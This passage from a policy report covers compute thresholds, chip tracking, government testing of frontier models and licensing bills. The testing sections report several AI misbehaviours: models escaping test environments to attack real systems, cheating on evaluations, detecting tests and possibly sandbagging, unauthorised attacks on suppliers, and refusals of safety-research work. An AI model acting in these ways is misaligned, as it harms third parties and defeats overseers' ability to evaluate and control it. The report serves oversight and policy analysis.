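Security is a harder problem. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the secret key, allowing a computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. They propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. It is not yet known whether it would work as well on hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and run at different temperatures.

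CSET still considers timed signals, backed by physical inspections, the best available approach. It would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and have a certified third party run the servers. That would amount to a partial chip register. CSET also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention, and expects it to help mainly by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs.

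A chip in Malaysia passes a location check even if a Chinese company is renting it. Location checks and customer checks address different loopholes, so a regulator needs both.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a requirement for such checks since May 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

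The committee's text allows periodic audits at the buyer's premises as well as timed signals, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that owners can move chips before a scheduled audit, but the department could fix this by ordering visits at short notice. The text also appears to cover chips only when someone exports or transfers them, which would leave out those already in foreign data centres.

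The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The H100 demonstration supports his claim about the basic method but does not show how well the method would resist tampering.

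The bill's best chance of becoming law is to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, listed it among three chip bills due to go into the Senate version. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review chip exports. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but they were still not law.

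### Satellite images and power use

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it needs cooling equipment and a substation. Analysts can estimate its power from the number and type of cooling units, then use the power to estimate how many chips it holds. The research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates for large sites, using building permits as well as satellite images. The chip count is rough, since a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, but only 50,000 if each needs 2 kilowatts.

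Images do not identify the tenant, and a small site inside an office or factory may escape notice. Electricity companies have better data on a site's hourly power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a determined state tried to disguise it.

These methods are most useful for checking the others. If a company declares 50,000 chips at a site that never draws more than 20 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else, because running them all would take about 70 megawatts. Images also don't require the owner's consent. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally, and any they already have are secret.

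| Source of information | Who holds it | Maturity at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | In use voluntarily, as ordinary bookkeeping |
| Central chip register | Nobody | On paper |
| Export licences | BIS | In use with legal force |
| Customer checks abroad | Data centres and exporters; BIS through licences | In use with legal force since November 2026, results unknown |
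| Location checks | Chip designers or owners | Prototype |
| Satellite images and power estimates | Researchers, intelligence agencies, electricity companies | In use voluntarily by researchers |

### Two ways to count a training run

A company's chips indicate how much training compute it could use, but the legal thresholds depend on how much it actually used. There are two standard ways to estimate that amount.

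One starts from the model. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

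6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The other starts from the hardware, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. Suppose the developer used 50,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed they averaged), for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds:

50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

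The results differ by only 8%, but they fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The developer may have rounded its utilisation up from 37%, which would account for the difference. Or the chips may have done work that the first formula leaves out, such as repeating some calculations to save memory.

Each method can also produce large errors. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the first formula should count only those. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 400 billion for each token, counting them all would multiply the answer by five. The hardware method relies on a chip's peak speed, which depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who takes the speed from one format and the utilisation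 from the other will be wrong by a factor of about two.

The developer knows the inputs to the first formula, and a data centre operator can supply most of the inputs to the second. A regulator that asks each separately gets two partly independent estimates, and a large gap between the estimates is a reason to ask questions.

### What belongs in the total?

Both calculations above cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Developers do a good deal more. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it another six. Developers also have existing models write synthetic data for a new one to learn from. With some plausible, invented quantities, the example grows as follows:

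| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens of attempts | 8 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data from a model with 1 trillion parameters | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| An earlier pre-training run that failed halfway | ½ × 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
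| Answering users after release, 1,000 trillion tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 1,000 trillion | 8.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Adding reinforcement learning alone raises the lower estimate above 10<sup>26</sup>, to 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Adding the synthetic data brings it to 1.32 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and adding the failed run brings it to 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The failed run could arguably be left out, because the finished model contains nothing from it unless the developer restarted from a saved copy. But an inspector who adds up chip-hours will find that work on the same machines and must be able to distinguish it from the rest.

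In this example, running the model for users takes eight times as much compute as pre-training. No training threshold includes this compute, although it affects how dangerous a model is. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they use more compute on each answer, so a trained model can become more capable without any change in its training compute.

Distillation causes the opposite problem. Suppose a developer trains a small model, with 30 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens generated by the large one. That takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a fiftieth of the large model's pre-training. Adding the compute used to generate those tokens brings the total to 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, still just below 10<sup>25</sup>, even though the small model may have inherited much of the large one's ability. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address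 this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

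California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report on all three states. The discussion of licensing covers what these laws require of developers.

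The EU counts more kinds of computation than California does. The AI Act includes any computation meant to improve a model's abilities before release, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses. It therefore covers reinforcement learning but not safety evaluations. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. The example model's total would therefore be 1.32 × 10<sup>26</sup> under the EU's rules and perhaps 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> under California's.

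The European Commission published guidelines on estimating training compute in July 2025. Developers may use either standard method and should make an estimate before a large pre-training run begins. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer should record its assumptions. The guidelines also treat training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

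A margin of 30% is realistic, given how far honest estimates can differ, but it lets a developer exceed the threshold while reporting a figure below it. A developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold, and still have met the standard of accuracy. A regulator could ask for the full calculation from anyone who reports more than about 70% of the threshold. California's statute has no error margin or prescribed method, so a developer near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has to choose its own and be ready to defend the choice.

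### Is compute worth counting?

Critics object that a FLOP total is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds will probably miss the models that matter. Distillation, extra compute at the time of use and progress in training methods all support this view. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, another developer could match it with an eighth as much compute and stay below the American thresholds. A specialised model for biology may be dangerous at a far smaller size.

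Compute is the one thing a regulator can count before a model exists. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained, but the order for 50,000 chips, the electricity contract and the planned length of the training run all exist months earlier. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute governance, defended compute thresholds on roughly these grounds in 2024. They proposed using thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then deciding what to do next based on tests of the finished model.

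That division of labour answers much of the objection, but only for the first developer to reach a new level of ability. Unfamiliar abilities are most likely to appear in the largest training runs, which few companies can afford, so a compute threshold catches the right firms and places little burden on the rest. It does much less about imitators who follow more cheaply a year or two later. For them, a regulator needs evaluations and the power to designate a model below the threshold, a power the Commission has. Counting compute also would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards.

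Legislators can also change the threshold, though it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Falling training costs are a reason to lower it, but growing budgets push an increasing number of ordinary models over it, which is a reason to raise it. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definition needs updating.

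Compute counting has reached the highest maturity grade as a legal tool in the EU and California, but developers still supply the numbers. Methods for proving that a set of chips did the declared work and nothing else are much less advanced.

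## Could a government test a dangerous model within weeks?

Compute records can help a regulator find a model, but they don't show what it can do. A team that already has access to the model, equipment and a good set of test tasks can give a first answer about its hacking ability within weeks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported UK AISI's results about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, on 7 April 2026. But UK AISI had received the model before the announcement and had been building its tests since 2023. A government that started from nothing after an incident could not expect to work as quickly. For biology or loss of control, even an experienced team would have less to base an answer on.

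### Getting access

Testers need a version of the model without the developer's safeguards, which block many of the requests they would need to make from an ordinary customer account. Under CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, developers supply models with few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Agencies without such an agreement may wait a long time for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure in the United States, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

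The agreement also has to cover later versions, because a regulator that approves a model after testing one version may be approving versions it has not examined. After publishing its first results on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version of the model, which completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had never finished.

Testers can get an open-weight model within hours, but testing it is harder. Users can remove the model's safeguards, so testers must do the same, perhaps by retraining it, before they know how dangerous it is. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that open-weight models therefore need their own tests, and that nobody can write good ones at the last moment.

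### Securing the premises

To find out how well a model can hack, testers give it attack tools and switch off its filters. In 2026, several models in such tests reached real systems outside the test environment. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four cases involving its Claude models. Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

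UK AISI had its own case in July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alarm, but the activity had started three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to monitor the test as it ran.

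UK AISI has since decided that testers must justify any internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. On 1 October, nine weeks after the incident, it described the changes it had made and the work that remained. This timeline is the best public indication of how long it takes to secure a test environment, and AISI already had an environment and experienced staff.

A model that is completely sealed off, with no websites or software repositories to use, may fail tasks it could do in the real world and may more easily detect that it is being tested. A good facility would therefore need convincing copies of the services an attacker relies on, inside an isolated network. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with dedicated high-security computing facilities. It estimates that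 this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The lowest set-up estimate is about ten times CAISI's annual funding.

An emergency makes all this harder, because the model may already have broken out of one environment and the people testing it are in a hurry. Regulators lack both the tests and the isolated facilities to run them in.

### Choosing the tests

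Cyber tests come in two main kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden data. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to link many steps. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

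According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

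To compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others, CAISI used a broader mix of nine public benchmarks, covering fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and one in-house test of moving software between programming languages. Public benchmarks are quick to run and their results are easy to compare, but a model's training data may have included their questions and answers. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, launched a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data.

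For emergencies, the US government has a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI oversees the group, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. That mix of expertise would take a long time to assemble after an incident. TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks when the testing agreements became public in May.

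### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models do better on difficult tasks when they can work for longer, and testers limit how long they work with a token budget. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when comparing models over time, and up to 100 million on its ranges. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the higher limit.

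Staff time is scarcer than money, which is rarely the obstacle. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens, which cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. But testers have to try different tools and instructions to find what works best for a new model, then read what it did. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty.

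The reading matters because models cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its list of publications. A model that finds the answer file without breaking into anything gets a high score for a skill it may not have. Automated tools can flag suspicious passages, but a person still has to interpret those passages.

### Compared with what?

A success rate of 73% means little without something to compare it with. UK AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it was 16 minutes.

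Human baselines are slow to collect. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few experts have attempted those. A government could not realistically find enough specialists and time them on day-long tasks during a crisis.

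Results from earlier models are quicker to use, if testers kept them and ran every model under the same conditions. They can show whether a new model is clearly more capable, but not whether the earlier models were safe.

### Why might a passed test not settle the matter?

A short test can miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, a test with ten attempts has about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of recording no successes. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The newer version's 3 successes in 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, are better evidence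 of progress.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave accordingly. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment testing what an AI agent could learn from inside a sealed environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. When the institute replayed the July incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but stated more often that they were being tested, so their better conduct might not carry over to situations they believe are real.

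A model noticing that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. In a hacking test, the model still has to know how to break into a network to get a high score, so a high score remains informative. A low score is harder to interpret because the model could have held back on purpose.

Even good tests stop being useful as models improve. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the small token budget, so the institute could no longer measure the limit of its ability. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a new set of tasks up to four times as long as the best model can manage would last a little over nine months. IFP assumes in its budget for CAISI that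 tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which already looks wrong for cyber tests.

Even perfect scores would leave some uncertainty. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It is now building ranges with active defences, which should give a better idea of the danger to a bank or a power company.

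### From a score to a decision

Governments have no agreed score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have used the two models' similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. One could equally conclude that OpenAI was too relaxed. The scores cannot settle that dispute, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

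Comparing a closed model with open-weight models can help a regulator judge what restricting it would achieve. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, keeping a closed model off the market gives defenders roughly half a year before a model with similar cyber capabilities is free to download.

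A government could write its decision rule before it sees any results, much as bank supervisors set a scenario before a stress test. The rule would specify the tests, the number of attempts, the token budget and what the government would do for each range of scores. Writing it in advance would make it harder to set a threshold to suit a particular company. Officials would still need room for judgement, since the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody wrote a test for.

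Decision-makers also have to take the testers' findings into account. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the Mythos-class model days before the June restriction, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

| Step | What has to exist beforehand | Documented timing |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Agreements that cover later versions and versions without safeguards | Weeks or more for an agency without an agreement |
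| Secure the premises | An isolated network and live monitoring | UK AISI still had work to do nine weeks after its incident |
| Choose tests | Unpublished tasks that current models cannot already solve | UK AISI has been building its cyber tests since 2023 |
| Draw out full ability | Tools, a large token budget and people to read the records | No published figure |
| Compare | Timed experts and stored results from earlier models | About 20 hours for one expert to attempt one large range |
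| Decide | A written rule and a named official | Up to 30 days for the whole review in the US voluntary framework |

### Who could do the testing?

UK AISI has the strongest public record of any government tester. It says its funding is £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, but it cannot stop a release or compel a developer to take part in testing.

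CAISI has far less money than UK AISI. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan brought that to about $15 million in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer counts the loan and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

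CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although in July UK AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still no permanent head. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House might tone down unwelcome findings, while others think that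 being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that CAISI have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. Most of the money would go to staff, who would cost $65 million at about $351,000 each, including benefits and other employment costs. Overheads would add 10%, bringing the budget to $71 million. Outside contracts and compute would add 10% and 8% of that amount, for a total of $84 million. The think tank also estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million and could run basic tests, but would have little capacity for anything else.

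The estimate is plausible, since UK AISI does similar work with £66 million (about $88 million). It may be too low if tests need replacing every year, and it would not pay for the high-security facilities in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. The Institute for Progress calls its estimate a minimum. The institute also proposes placing CAISI staff inside AI companies, where they could get to know a model before an emergency.

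Official plans are much smaller. The White House's request for the 2027 budget year, prepared before Mythos appeared, was $27 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law. According to Transformer, the bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Even with more money, neither the White House nor the companies would have to act on what CAISI finds.

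The European Union has the opposite mix of strengths, with legal powers that no American or British tester can match. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

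The AI Office's technical capacity is harder to judge. The Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and testing models is only one of the Office's jobs. The same year, the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help evaluate risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Once those contracts are in place, contractors could add skilled people quickly. It is unknown whether the Office could go from a formal demand to a finished test within weeks.

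Private testers could do some of the work, but most depend on developers for access and income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they choose. This is a fair criticism of much of the market, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes also test models. The federation wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

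### How mature are the tests?

Government cyber tests are graded "in use voluntarily", the fourth of the five maturity grades. Testers in Britain and the United States run them on new models, often before release, and can score most results automatically. The tests' main weakness is that models are becoming too capable for them.

Biological and chemical tests are less advanced because nobody can safely try the real task, so testers mostly ask the model questions instead. The Institute for Progress cites research in which models did significantly better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. That is worrying, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. A better test gives some novices access to the model and others only the internet, then compares their laboratory work. This is hard to finish in a few weeks because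 testers have to recruit and supervise the participants. Question sets are in voluntary use, and the laboratory trials are at the pilot stage.

New tests are still being released. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks and the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The same month, AISI reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins. This was effective, but someone might be able to restore the ability with further training. A test of the model as released could therefore miss a danger that appears later.

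Loss-of-control tests are at the pilot stage. They check whether a model follows its operators' intentions when it has a chance not to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

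Bad behavior in a realistic simulation is good evidence of a problem, but good behavior is much weaker evidence of safety as long as testers cannot tell whether the model is behaving well because it thinks it is being watched. Tests run within weeks could therefore give a regulator a reason to stop a model, but they could not yet provide enough evidence that it would stay under control to justify letting it go ahead.

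## What must be in place before AI models can be licensed?

A government that can test a model still needs a way to approve or refuse it. A licensing authority has to decide on every model the licensing rule covers, including harmless ones, and may have to defend each decision in court.

American politicians have proposed versions of licensing for years, but Congress passed neither of the two bills described here. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2024 five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy run compulsory tests before a model could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's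 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration has since created a licensing system in practice, through steps such as the June export restriction. If so, developers need a licence, but most cannot look up the criteria.

### One application, step by step

A working licensing system has eight parts: a definition of who needs a licence, a standard to meet, a format for the evidence, qualified assessors, a secure filing system, deadlines, appeals, and rules for later changes. Suppose the United States requires a licence, and a developer called Alder finishes training a general-purpose model in January 2027, using 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

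Alder can tell that its model is large enough, because the American thresholds are set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. It is less clear what Alder needs permission to do. Its engineers may have been using the model inside the company for two months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before any customer had access to them, and a licence that applies only to public release would come too late to prevent that kind of incident.

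Alder's application stalls because there is no clear standard for judging it. American laws and bills mostly define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. If Alder estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that someone will use its model to cause such harm, nobody can say whether the model passes. American nuclear regulators have a benchmark of roughly one serious reactor core accident per 10,000 years of operation. They can estimate the accident rate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data.

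Officials could avoid relying on probabilities by writing conditional rules, such as "a model that completes this simulated attack must have these safeguards". They could do this now for cyberattacks, at least roughly, but not for loss of control.

Alder also has hundreds of pages of test results, in its own format. The nearest thing to a common form is the model report in the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, in which a developer describes the risks it examined and explains why it considers them acceptable. A form for licensing would also have to include the number of attempts and the token budget each test allowed, and the version of the model tested. Without those details, officials could not compare Alder's results with those of other developers.

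An independent assessor must then check the evidence, but the United States has no accredited assessors of frontier models, so the application stalls again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has nevertheless given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers will therefore choose auditors before there is an official test of an auditor's competence.

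Government testers could do the work if there were enough of them. Suppose a review occupies eight people for six weeks, and seven developers each submit five models or major updates a year. One team working 46 weeks a year can finish seven or eight reviews, so 35 reviews need five teams, or 40 testers who do nothing else. UK AISI could manage that, but it would occupy much of the staff at a body as small as CAISI.

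Alder's file describes unfixed weaknesses in its safeguards, so Alder cannot send the file by ordinary email. Large developers already use a confidential channel to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The federal government has an online system for export licences, but its forms cover buyers and destinations. To receive files like Alder's, the government would need a more secure system, with rules on which officials may open which files.

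A deadline protects Alder from waiting indefinitely, but the law must also specify what happens if the authority misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI runs late, the developer may go ahead, so a model could be released without a finished evaluation because CAISI had too few staff. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an understaffed office would impose a pause that no legislator had voted for.

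If the authority refuses, Alder can go to court, but the model may no longer be competitive by the time the court rules. A panel with technical training and security clearance could decide faster, though somebody would have to recruit and clear its members beforehand.

Suppose instead that the authority approves. A week later Alder retrains the model slightly and loosens a filter that customers find annoying. The EU's test for modifications made by other companies is based on how much compute they used, so it would miss the loosened filter, which takes none. The US Food and Drug Administration has a better approach. It lets makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in their original application and then make those changes without applying again. An AI licence could do the same for routine updates and require a new review if the developer weakens a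 safeguard or the model scores much higher on a dangerous ability.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Going from that draft to a bill took seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The July version would mainly require federal licences for private "independent verification organisations" that assess developers. Only the very largest developers would need one of these organisations to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. Other large developers would need a third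 party to certify that they followed their chosen framework, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk.

Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The office that would run the scheme is another weak point. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, the original draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. The July bill kept very little of this, and one critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

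Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is a true licensing scheme because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Private verification organisations would supply the evidence for approval. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require it (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

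The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors also promise due process and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

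| Bill | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to block | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New Commerce Department regulator | Reports by private verifiers | Yes, but no binding safety standard to apply | Once there are licensed verifiers |
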